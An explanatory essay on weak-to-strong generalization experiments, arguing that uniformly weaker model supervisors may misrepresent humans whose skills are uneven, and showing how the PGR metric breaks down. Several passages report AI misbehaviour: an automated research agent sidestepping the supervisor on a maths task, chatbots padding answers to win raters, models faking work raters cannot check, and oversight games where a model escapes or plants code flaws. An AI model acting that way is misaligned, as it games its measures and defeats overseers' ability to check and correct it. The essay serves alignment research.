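# Uniformly weaker model supervisors and uneven human skill in weak-to-strong experiments

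## Weak supervisors, strong students and capability profiles

Weak-to-strong generalization is studied in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It occurs when a model performs better than the less capable supervisor whose labels trained it. The weak supervisor provides the labels, which are answers that the more capable model, the strong student, learns to reproduce. In the experiments, the supervisor is a small language model and the student is a large one. They stand for a future case in which a human supervises an AI system that surpasses people.

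### Why humans may become weak supervisors

Developers often shape a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works only if those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement", while the outputs people must judge keep getting longer and more complex. When a hurried rater misjudges an answer, training passes the mistake on to the model.

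*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways direct human supervision can fall behind. Models may do too much for people to check, or what they do may be too hard to check. Volume is the milder problem, since a developer can hire more raters or train an automatic grader to copy them. The usual example of difficulty is a million-line program. Someone who cannot follow the code cannot tell whether it does what the user asked, whether the model has described it honestly or whether it is safe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) used this example to describe models that did not exist yet. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it too, but adds that models already write vast amounts of code.

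One response is to help the human make better judgments, for instance with AI-written critiques or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Weak-to-strong research instead studies how much a capable student can learn from the human's labels despite their errors.

### The three training runs

Nobody can measure this directly in the case that matters. To score a superhuman student, a researcher needs the correct answers, and by assumption no human has them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got round the problem by putting a small model in the human's place and using tasks whose answers are known. For each task they carried out three training runs:

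1. **Supervisor.** They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which means that they gave an already trained model some further training on the task. The small model then answered a fresh set of questions, and its answers became the weak labels. Its accuracy on test questions is the weak performance.
2. **Student.** They fine-tuned a large model on the weak labels. In this run the large model gets no correct labels except those that the small model happened to get right, and nothing marks which ones those are.
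3. **Ceiling.** They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, is the estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

It is hard to predict what the student will learn. Training rewards it for matching the supervisor, so it could learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. But the student is a large model that already learned a great deal in pretraining. If it can already tell sound code from faulty code, the labels only have to show that the task calls for this knowledge, and the supervisor doesn't have to teach it the difference.

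To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if every label had been correct. In one of their side experiments, on recognising objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which scored 56.6%. The student, a classifier built on a newer vision model, scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.42.

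### What the experiments found

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results differed a good deal across the three kinds of task.

The most encouraging results came from 22 language datasets covering ethics, common sense, reading comprehension, sentiment and similar topics, all recast as two-choice questions. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4, as the student of a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model), typically recovered about half of the gap. That figure is rounded, and for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student, the median across datasets was closer to 25%.

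A change to the training objective, the confidence loss, lifted that median to nearly 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the supervisor's label. The confidence loss adds a second term, which penalises the student for being unsure of its own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the supervisor's label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no)

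"Mismatch" means cross-entropy, the standard measure of how far a predicted probability lies from a target. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding moves so that half of each batch comes out as yes, which suits datasets with equally many of each answer. The student therefore trains on a blend of the supervisor's predictions and its own, and once α reaches 0.75, the student's own predictions count three times as much as the supervisor's. This helps when the student is usually more accurate than the supervisor. But α is the same for every question, so on subjects where the supervisor is more accurate, the blend favors the less accurate predictions.

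The gain also seems to depend on the size of the gap between supervisor and student. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the evidence for an average benefit was weak (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test). Burns and colleagues had found little or no benefit when supervisor and student were close in size.

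On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Results improved when a small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next.

The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a human rater preferred. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, and OpenAI reported that the confidence method did not work on this data. This was the weakest result of the three tasks, and it matters most because reward modelling is the closest of them to how developers actually train assistants. The task also defines the correct label as whatever the human rater chose, even though the experiment is about humans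 who can no longer judge.

The setup is still in use. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents search for better training methods on a similar preference task with small open models, scored by PGR. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic reports that the best method carried over to mathematics (0.94) and less fully to coding (0.47), but brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training tools. Automated researchers now optimise PGR directly, so it matters more than it did in 2023 whether PGR measures what it seems to.

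### What the analogy leaves out

Burns and colleagues stress two differences between their setup and the future supervision of superhuman models. The first, imitation saliency, is that a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, and so may copy its supervisor more readily than today's large models copy small ones. The second, pretraining leakage, is that the large models' training data already contained human-level work on tasks like these, so eliciting that skill may have been easier than eliciting superhuman knowledge that appears in no text.

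The list does not include uneven skill. The closest remark, made under imitation saliency, is that weak models today may make different types of errors from those humans will make when they supervise superhuman models. The paper also proposes having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models to check whether the results look similar. One set of experiments in its appendices varies which questions the supervisor gets wrong, and another trains students only on easy questions, but neither uses a supervisor that is better than its student at some skills and much worse at others.

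Research on office work calls this kind of unevenness "jaggedness". In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On a business problem chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The tasks had looked about equally hard to people. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks the model does well and tasks it does badly, and it is jagged because it does not follow people's sense of difficulty. In the journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe jaggedness as a systematic mismatch between how well AI does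 on different tasks and what one would expect from human abilities.

In weak-to-strong research the word has to describe a relation between a supervisor and a student. A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each skill, for a person or a model. Lay the supervisor's profile beside the student's, taking the strong ceiling as the student's score, and two patterns are of interest:

- In a **uniform gap**, the supervisor is worse than the student at every skill, by a similar margin.
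- In a **jagged profile**, the supervisor is better than the student at some skills and much worse at others.

A supervisor could also trail the student on every skill, but by five points on one and forty on another. That gap is uneven, but the profile is not jagged in the sense used here, because the supervisor is never ahead.

### Two supervisors with the same average

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose we test four skills, A to D, with 1,000 two-choice questions each. The strong ceiling is 90% on every skill. One supervisor is a small model and the other is a human.

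| Skill | Strong ceiling | Small-model supervisor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% (300 errors) | 95% (50 errors) |
| B | 90% | 70% (300 errors) | 95% (50 errors) |
| C | 90% | 70% (300 errors) | 50% (500 errors) |
| D | 90% | 70% (300 errors) | 40% (600 errors) |
| All four | 90% | 70% (1,200 errors) | 70% (1,200 errors) |

Both supervisors average 70%, with 1,200 errors each in 4,000 answers, so an experiment that recorded only overall accuracy could not distinguish them. The small model is uniformly weaker than the student, scoring 20 points lower in all four categories. The human's skill is uneven, at five points above the student on A and B, 40 below on C and 50 below on D.

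With two choices, random guessing scores 50% on average, so the human does no better than chance on C. On D the human gets only 400 of 1,000 questions right, which is far too few to be bad luck. A human with that score must be following a misleading cue.

The usual way of choosing models excludes such supervisors. Wen and colleagues picked their two models partly because there was a substantial gap between them and partly because the small one did better than random on the tasks. Both conditions are sensible, since without a gap there would be little to recover, and a supervisor no better than random would give the student little to learn from. But the first condition rules out skills like A and B and the second rules out skills like C and D, so the human in the example could not have been the weak supervisor on any of the four.

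### PGR when the supervisor is ahead

PGR assumes that the strong ceiling lies above the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, notes that PGR usually falls between 0 and 1, which is a fair expectation when the gap is uniform. The assumption fails on skill A, where the human scores 95% and the ceiling is 90%. The denominator is then 90 − 95 = −5, which flips the sign of the result.

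Take a student that scores 93% on skill A. Its PGR is (93 − 95) / (90 − 95) = 0.4, which reads as a respectable partial success, although the student is worse than its supervisor. A student that scores 97% gets (97 − 95) / (90 − 95) = −0.4. That reads as a failure, and the student is better than its supervisor. The whole scale runs backwards:

| Student's score on skill A | Compared with the human (95%) | PGR |
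|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10 points worse | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5 points worse | 1.0 |
| 93% | 2 points worse | 0.4 |
| 95% | equal | 0 |
| 97% | 2 points better | −0.4 |

The upper rows are more likely in practice. The ceiling run reached only 90% with correct labels, so a student trained on the human's slightly flawed labels would normally reach 90% or less. Students can sometimes pass the ceiling, since *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that training on carefully filtered weak labels occasionally beat training on correct ones. But on the skills where the human knows more, PGR will tend to be 1 or higher, and the further the student falls below the human, the better its PGR will look.

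Pooling the skills avoids the odd per-skill values but hides the skills on which the student is worse than its supervisor. Suppose the human's student scores 85% on all four skills. Its PGR over the whole set is (85 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.75, and a student of the small model with the same scores would also get 0.75. The small model's student has improved on its supervisor by 15 points on every skill, while the human's student has gained 35 points on C and 45 on D but is 10 points worse than its supervisor on A and B. If A and B are the skills that matter for safety, reporting 0.75 is misleading. Averaging the four separate PGRs is even more misleading, because the mean of 2, 2, 0.875 and 0.9 is 1.44, which wrongly suggests that the student scored well above the 90% ceiling.

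PGR can become unreliable even before the supervisor overtakes the student, because noise is magnified when the gap it divides by is small. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could still recover the truth. They scored the classifiers with a version of PGR. On a dataset about authors, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the method. On another about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and PGR was negative for every method. They attributed the extreme values to the narrow gaps and averaged the raw scores across datasets before computing their summary figure.

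A human who is better than the student at some skills and worse at others will be about equal to it on some skill, where the denominator is near zero. The simplest remedy is to report the three accuracies for each skill separately, along with the student's score minus the supervisor's. On skill A, that difference is −2 points for the student at 93% and +2 points for the student at 97%.

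## The case for a uniformly weaker model as a stand-in

Burns and colleagues present their setup as one step in a series of experiments that should resemble the real problem more closely over time. They never claimed that a small model is like a human supervisor in every way.

### Removing one difference at a time

Before 2023, most researchers studying the supervision of superhuman AI either worked on theory and toy problems or observed people supervising the models of the day. Those people were mostly more capable than the models, but supervisors of superhuman AI would be less capable than the models they supervise. Weak-to-strong experiments recreate that gap by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Burns and colleagues say this removes one of the main disanalogies in earlier work, and that the setup is not final.

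The paper's appendix on method defines a setup as analogous if its results do not rest on assumptions that will break down later. It recommends that researchers list their assumptions, vary them to see whether the results change, and revise the setup as they learn what future models look like. It also recommends that others look for new disanalogies and fix them. On this view, uneven human skill is one more assumption to test, and anyone who thinks it matters should build a supervisor with uneven skill and see whether the results change.

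Using a uniformly weaker model as a stand-in is a sensible way to do research, but this justifies the programme more than it justifies any particular result. Nobody can say whether the 2023 findings carry over to uneven supervisors until someone runs the comparison. If researchers spend years selecting methods on pairs with a uniform gap before testing uneven ones, they may end up with methods that depend on that gap.

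Burns and colleagues give another reason for the experiments in their appendix. If a model at GPT-3's level could teach GPT-4 to follow instructions, developers would need fewer human labels. The small model would then be the real supervisor rather than a stand-in for humans. They count this as a sign of progress but say it is not enough, because alignment researchers too often choose what is useful now over what resembles the future problem.

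### One task at a time

The experiment starts from a single task, meaning a dataset and a way of scoring answers to it. If the task is to decide whether a program has a security hole, and people are worse at this than the student, their better judgement of poetry has no effect on the labels. Researchers can therefore divide people's uneven skills into separate tasks, each with a single gap between people and the student, and study the tasks on which people are behind. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies this design to preference data, with a separate supervisor, student and ceiling for each source of data.

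People are better than the model at the remaining tasks, so ordinary supervision should be enough there. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in a LessWrong post soon after the original paper appeared, notes that supervised learning normally relies on labellers who are more capable than the model. For tasks where people are not better, he recommends testing methods one domain at a time, withholding the correct answers and using a weaker language model as a proxy for the human. Jan Leike, a co-author of the original paper, suggests a similar split in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, with developers supervising directly, with AI assistance, wherever that works and relying on generalization elsewhere.

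This works well if tasks are as separate as the datasets. But Burns and colleagues hope to elicit judgements about whether a behaviour is safe, a statement is true, a model has followed an instruction, or code is secure. Judging safety may require knowledge of chemistry in one case and office politics in the next.

Judging a single answer can also require several skills. When a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, one reply might be warm and clear but get the dose wrong, while another is stiff but correct. A rater who judges tone well and knows no pharmacology may prefer the first. The label records only which reply the rater preferred, so the developer cannot keep the sound judgement about tone and discard the bad one about the dose. The task-by-task argument would hold if raters were asked about tone and dose separately, but that would mean collecting different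 data, and the developer would still have to know which of the two questions the rater can answer.

Reward modelling was the most mixed of the original tasks, since users ask ChatGPT about almost anything, and its PGR of about 10% was the worst result. It is tempting to blame the mixture. However, the supervisor in that experiment was a small model, so the result is not direct evidence about supervisors with uneven skill. Burns and colleagues also found other things that held the students back:

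- **Overfitting to the supervisor's errors.** When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment added about 5 points to PGR, although finding that moment requires correct labels.
- **Unfamiliarity with the task.** Some extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 points. The ceiling model received the same extra training, so this was not just a matter of a better student.

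Together the two changes brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, comparable to the other tasks. The paper does not explain the remaining difference. Wen and colleagues also used chat preferences and report a PGR of 0.97, so mixed data alone does not prevent a student from recovering nearly the whole gap. However, their supervisor was again a small model. They suspect that their method failed on Claude Sonnet 4 because the way they asked the model to choose between replies gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. These results do not separate the effect of mixed skills from that of an uneven supervisor.

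### If AI becomes better at everything

If AI eventually exceeds people at every skill, a supervisor that is weaker at every skill is the right thing to study. This also seems to be the hardest case, because people would have no area of superior knowledge to rely on. A method that works there should also work earlier, while people still have some advantages. Much of the literature assumes AI will reach this point. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, says that surpassing the weak model could eventually mean exceeding human capabilities.

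The step from the hardest case to the earlier ones holds provided that the earlier human is at least as good as the small model on every skill. A human with the same average as the small model who is better on some skills must be worse on others, and so fails this condition. In the four-skill example, the small model is 70% accurate on every skill, while the human is 95% accurate on A and B, 50% on C and 40% on D. A method that works with 70% accuracy on every skill may not work when accuracy on D is 40%. Even a gap that runs in the same direction on every skill can still vary in size.

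A bigger difficulty is the timing in Burns and colleagues' plan. They want to use weak-to-strong methods to align the first model that can automate alignment research, rather than a vastly superhuman one, and have that model work out how to align its successors. They expect it to be "qualitatively superhuman along important dimensions", so it may not be superhuman on others. Their assumptions include that moderately superhuman models will be sufficient to solve alignment, with a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and that such models will be around for long enough to do the work. They do not think either assumption is safe by default. But if both hold, researchers will need the methods before AI surpasses humans at everything, unless its last weaknesses disappear very early. How long the unevenness will last is an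 open question.

Leike saw part of this problem. He puts superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and aims at models less than four beyond it. Ordinary weak-to-strong training might cover one of those four, the relative ease of judging work rather than producing it might cover another one or two, and AI-assisted supervision might cover the rest. He calls these figures a rough guess and says they are hard to estimate because models and people have such different skills. GPT-4, then the leading model, would beat anyone at trivia but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms human alignment researchers at every relevant task will therefore be far ahead of them at many tasks, and may be more than four orders of magnitude beyond human level.

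Developers can therefore wait for a model that beats its supervisors at everything relevant, but by then the gap may be too wide for the methods to work. Or they can start with a less capable model, which its supervisors will still outperform on some of the work.

Radhakrishnan thinks that people will eventually need AI to generalize from problems they can judge to harder ones they cannot, but probably only after AI has transformed the world and much of the safety research is done. Until then, he would rather train AI on difficult subjects that people judge well, such as cryptography, and hope that the training carries over to alignment research. His near-term plan therefore depends on human skill being uneven, even though he is among those who recommend a weaker model as a proxy.

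### Speed and cost

Experiments with human supervisors can take weeks to set up, and each person may need tens of minutes to make a hard judgement. Using a model as the supervisor avoids these delays. Researchers can choose any two models and any task with known answers, and can vary the supervisor's strength. Burns and colleagues did this to plot results against the size of the gap between supervisor and student. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, each training run took less than two hours. The AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, and tried more ideas than any team could have tried with human labellers.

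This is a strong reason to use models as supervisors, but a weaker reason to use ones that are worse at everything, because a small model trained heavily on some subjects and lightly on others would cost about as much to run.

When experiments are easy to repeat, it is also easier to find methods that work only under the conditions of the test. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified that entry. The agents' second-best method was legitimate but relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on coding, where those predictions were much poorer. Like the confidence loss, such methods depend on the student usually being right, so a test set on which the student is always better than the supervisor will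 favour them.

### One general rating per model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the idea of a generally weaker overseer a mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Both receive Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

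P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard rated 100 points lower wins about 36% of the time.

Each model has one general rating, for which the researchers used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. It also has a domain rating for each role in each game. A line with a flat stretch at either end connects the two:

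- Below some general rating *g*₁, the model cannot really play, and its domain rating stays at a minimum.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, domain rating = minimum + slope × (general rating − *g*₁).
- Above *g*₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and further ability brings no benefit.

The minimum, the slope and the two thresholds can differ between games, and between Guards and Houdinis in the same game. Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to 14 language models in four games, leaving out the flat stretches where they were not needed to fit the data. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each newly trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one.

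| Game | Guard's job | As general ratings rise | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis stay nearly level | 9.4% |

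A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. The general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, so all four estimates rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

The framework allows for some unevenness. In Backdoor Code, Guards start with an advantage over Houdinis of the same general rating, so a generally weaker overseer can still be ahead in that game. But the framework predicts the same domain rating in each game for any two models with the same general rating, whatever their individual strengths. This is a fair first approximation for language models, because their scores on different tests tend to rise together.

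Even a rating for a single domain can combine different skills. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their planted flaws worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models, so the higher ratings reflected better coding, with about the same ability to deceive a reviewer.

Engels and colleagues tested no human overseers, and they left training on weak labels to future work. People could play these games and earn a domain rating in each, but someone who beats the AI on skills A and B and can only guess on C has no single general rating that fits all three. The lines relating general ratings to domain ratings therefore could not predict how that person would do in a game nobody had yet tried.

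## The case that uneven human skill changes the problem

People and small models probably make mistakes on different kinds of tasks, and researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that people can judge reliably in areas where no small model can, so experiments with uniformly weaker supervisors understate what human supervision can achieve. Others argue that these experiments overstate it, because human errors are concentrated in whole subjects that nobody can check.

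### Narrowly superhuman models

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), published two years before the first weak-to-strong experiments, proposed that researchers practise on models that could already outperform some people at some tasks. Her example was health advice from GPT-3. The model had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to answer like a random internet user because it had learned to continue internet text. Cotra asked how people who know less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

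The proposal covers "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down a formula for success. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but it falls outside the proposal because the rules of Go determine who wins, and that result is enough to train on. Giving advice and writing stories have no such score, so training a model to do them depends on human judgement.

In Cotra's post, "narrowly superhuman" meant better than some large group of people at a particular task. A commenter objected to "narrowly", arguing that if GPT-3 knew more than the average person about medicine, it probably also knew more about mechanics, chemistry and politics. Cotra agreed that the term was awkward. A model that beats one group of people at medical advice will probably beat the same people at many other tasks, such as writing horror stories. But other people still beat the model at each task, such as doctors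 at medical advice and horror writers at horror stories.

Whether human supervisors' skill is uneven relative to the model's therefore depends on whom a developer hires. A crowd worker may be worse than the model at nearly everything, much like a small model, while a doctor may be better than it at medicine but far worse at contract law.

### Sandwiching

Cotra suggested a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to train the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise, and the more capable group sets the standard. For instance, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. Cotra agreed in the comments that the training should not involve the experts or use any of their data.

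*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed this into an experimental procedure. Non-experts repeatedly try to align a model, and experts then compare its behaviour with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In a first trial, participants tried to answer hard questions by discussing them with a language model. This worked imperfectly, but better than the researchers had expected. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software. A user without development expertise steers a model as it drafts a requirements document, and an expert judges how well the draft matches what the user wanted.

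This looks much like a weak-to-strong experiment, with the expert-trained model as the ceiling. But the supervisors are people who understand the task and lack only certain skills or knowledge. In one of Cotra's examples, people who are fluent in only one of the two languages supervise a translation model. Someone who speaks French and almost no English can tell whether a French translation sounds natural, but not whether it means what the English meant. A small translation model would probably be somewhat worse than a large one at both.

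The way researchers weaken a supervisor thus determines which skills it keeps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, for debate experiments, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Some researchers hide information from the judge, which leaves its reasoning intact, but future AI will probably reason better than people as well as know more. Others use a smaller language model as the judge, which may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Shah and colleagues add that the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between humans and superhuman AI.

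### The hopeful view

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) start by observing that people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses. In principle, a developer could combine human and AI judgements into a training signal better than either could provide alone. They call this complementarity and describe two ways to pursue it. In hybridization, people and AI judge separately and the developer chooses between their answers case by case. In rater assistance, an AI helps the person judge, for example by pointing out flaws.

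Shah and colleagues include the same argument in DeepMind's plans. They argue that people and AI work best together when their strengths differ, so developers should design the AI's assistance around those differences. They also warn that a persuasive AI explanation can lead raters to always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

A uniformly weaker supervisor offers much less to work with. It may catch an occasional mistake by the AI, but there is no skill on which anyone should generally prefer its answer. A toy model from Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, helps to show the difference. A job consists of several tasks, and its output is the product of how well each one goes. If it is cheap to split the job up and give each task to whichever of the human and the AI does it better, then

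output = max(human₁, AI₁) × max(human₂, AI₂) × …

Coey is writing about economic output, but the formula also fits a judgement that requires two skills, if success at one is independent of success at the other. In the earlier example, the human scored 95% on skill A and 50% on skill C, the small model scored 70% on both, and the strong model scored 90% on both. The strong model alone gets both parts right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the human judges A and the strong model judges C, this rises to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9). With the small model in place of the human, the best result is still 81%, because the strong model is better at both skills.

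People may also stay ahead of AI on questions about what people want, however capable it becomes. Jain and colleagues point out that people's answers to these questions are right by definition. They expect AI to become good at predicting human preferences, but doubt that it could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. No small model has this kind of authority, so a weak-to-strong experiment cannot reproduce it.

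The argument holds even if no one is good at everything. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) assumes that reliable knowledge is divided among specialists, none of whom can check a superhuman system's whole answer. It proposes training on complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. For example, a heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem.

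How much uneven human skill matters depends on how often people are right when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) argue for human involvement partly because AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they oversee. However, they found that people corrected the AI on only 8.9% of questions.

### The worried view

Another commenter on Cotra's post expected training on human feedback to produce work that looks good to the supervisors without being good. People who do not understand a subject may not even know which questions to ask. The commenter compared this to a business owner who doesn't know the law drawing up a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. An owner who was also a legal expert would usually end up with a much better contract. The commenter argued that people have faced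 this problem for centuries and still have no good solution.

The analogy also limits the hopeful claim about preferences, because the owner is the final authority on what the business wants but can still sign a contract that fails to provide it. Cotra agreed that work that only looks good is a major problem, but thought attempts at sandwiching could lead to the conceptual progress needed to solve it.

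Another concern from psychological research is that human errors often lean in one direction. Shah and colleagues list several biases that may affect raters, including a tendency to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They also discuss why reward models often score longer answers higher, possibly because raters value information and longer answers tend to contain more of it. But a rater who is tired or unable to judge the content may assume that longer is better, and the chatbot can then raise its score by padding its answers.

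A bias that raters share is worse than random carelessness. A developer can correct for independent mistakes by asking several raters and taking the majority answer, but if the raters all lack the same knowledge and fall back on the same rule, adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The concern is that a small model's errors are scattered enough that a capable student model won't learn them, while human errors form a pattern that it can learn. This assumes that small models' errors are more scattered than people's, which also needs testing.

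### Uneven skill and safety

In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued that AI may keep improving and still do badly at some important things. She tentatively concluded that teams of people and AI may remain useful for a long time, with people covering for the AI's weak spots. If so, it is worth studying how people come to trust an AI system and how to design the work they share, rather than assuming that AI will soon do all of it. She also suggested that AI's uneven ability is encouraging for AI control, an approach that assumes a powerful model may be misaligned and uses other AI systems to monitor and restrain it.

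Toner's remarks on timing are the most relevant to weak-to-strong research. If AI improved evenly, researchers could wait for better models before trying to automate safety work. With uneven progress, AI might lag at safety research, so she argues for pushing hard on it now. Waiting for AI to catch up there would also let it get further ahead of its supervisors in other skills, which is the problem Leike raised.

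The consequences also depend on which of an AI's skills are more advanced than the others. In a footnote, Cotra describes a helpful combination, an AI that is superhuman at certain kinds of engineering but below human level at understanding and manipulating people. Its owners might use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects without first learning to supervise superhuman models in general. Coey describes a dangerous combination, a model that explains bioweapons well but judges moral intent badly. He notes that people also differ from one another in their strengths, but that AI may be uneven in an "alien way" that existing institutions are not built to handle.

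### What each view predicts

None of these writers makes a numerical forecast, but their arguments imply different results for the small model and the human in the earlier example, even though both average 70%. Suppose that the small model's student recovers half the gap and reaches 80% on all four skills, against a ceiling of 90%. The human's student might then score as follows:

| View | Skills A and B | Skills C and D | Average, compared with the small model's student |
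|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness makes no difference | about 80% | about 80% | the same |
| Hopeful | close to 90% | above 70% on average | higher |
| Worried | close to 90% | close to the human's 50% and 40% | lower |

The hopeful and worried views are compatible on A and B, where the human's labels are good and the student should get close to its ceiling. They differ on C and D. A student that reached 90% on A and B and copied its supervisor on C and D would average 67.5%, below the 80% that the small model's student reaches. To exceed 80%, that student would have to average more than 70% on C and D after learning from labels that are right only 45% of the time.

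The hopeful view therefore needs more than good labels on A and B. Those labels might teach the student something that carries over to C and D, such as a general habit of giving true answers. Or the developer might identify and discard the unreliable labels. The student would then have to rely on its own judgement on C and D, although supervision was meant to avoid the need to trust that judgement.

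Some evidence supports the premise that both views share. Shi and colleagues found that committees of people were about as accurate overall as a leading AI model (62.5% and 65.3%), and that the errors of people and models overlapped less than the errors of two models. But they compared people with leading models rather than with a small model of equal accuracy, and did not train a student on either set of answers.

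The student's lowest score may also matter more than its average. Coey points out that worst-case performance matters more when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Strength in the wrong skill

One objection to the hopeful view is that people may remain excellent judges of tone, fairness and their own wishes, while the dangerous output may be a program with a hidden flaw or a safety argument that nobody can follow. Training could make this mismatch worse, because a model rewarded for approval gains a good deal from faking work, but only when its raters can't check it.

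Jain and colleagues offer a partial answer. A team of people and AI may be harder to exploit than either alone, since a trick aimed at the weaknesses of one may not fool the other. But this works only if one of them can judge the output. It also helps if the work can be divided. Coey notes that some messy jobs have to go entirely to a human or an AI. In the two-skill example, the choice would then be between the strong model at 81% and the human at 47.5% (0.95 × 0.5), and the human's advantage on A would go unused.

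A better reply is that people can use a skill they have to build checks for work they lack the skill to judge. *Can we safely automate alignment research* accepts that conceptual research will be hard to evaluate, because having humans think about it is a comparatively weak test. Experimental research is easier to judge. If AI can safely do a lot of it, some of that work can be used to develop better ways of evaluating everything else, including tools for detecting a model that is secretly working against its developers.

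Suppose nobody on a team can find the hidden flaws in a very long program, but everyone can judge an experiment. They could have a separate group plant 100 flaws in similar programs and count how many an AI reviewer finds. If it finds 95, their skill at judging experiments has given them some reason to trust the reviewer on programs they cannot check themselves.

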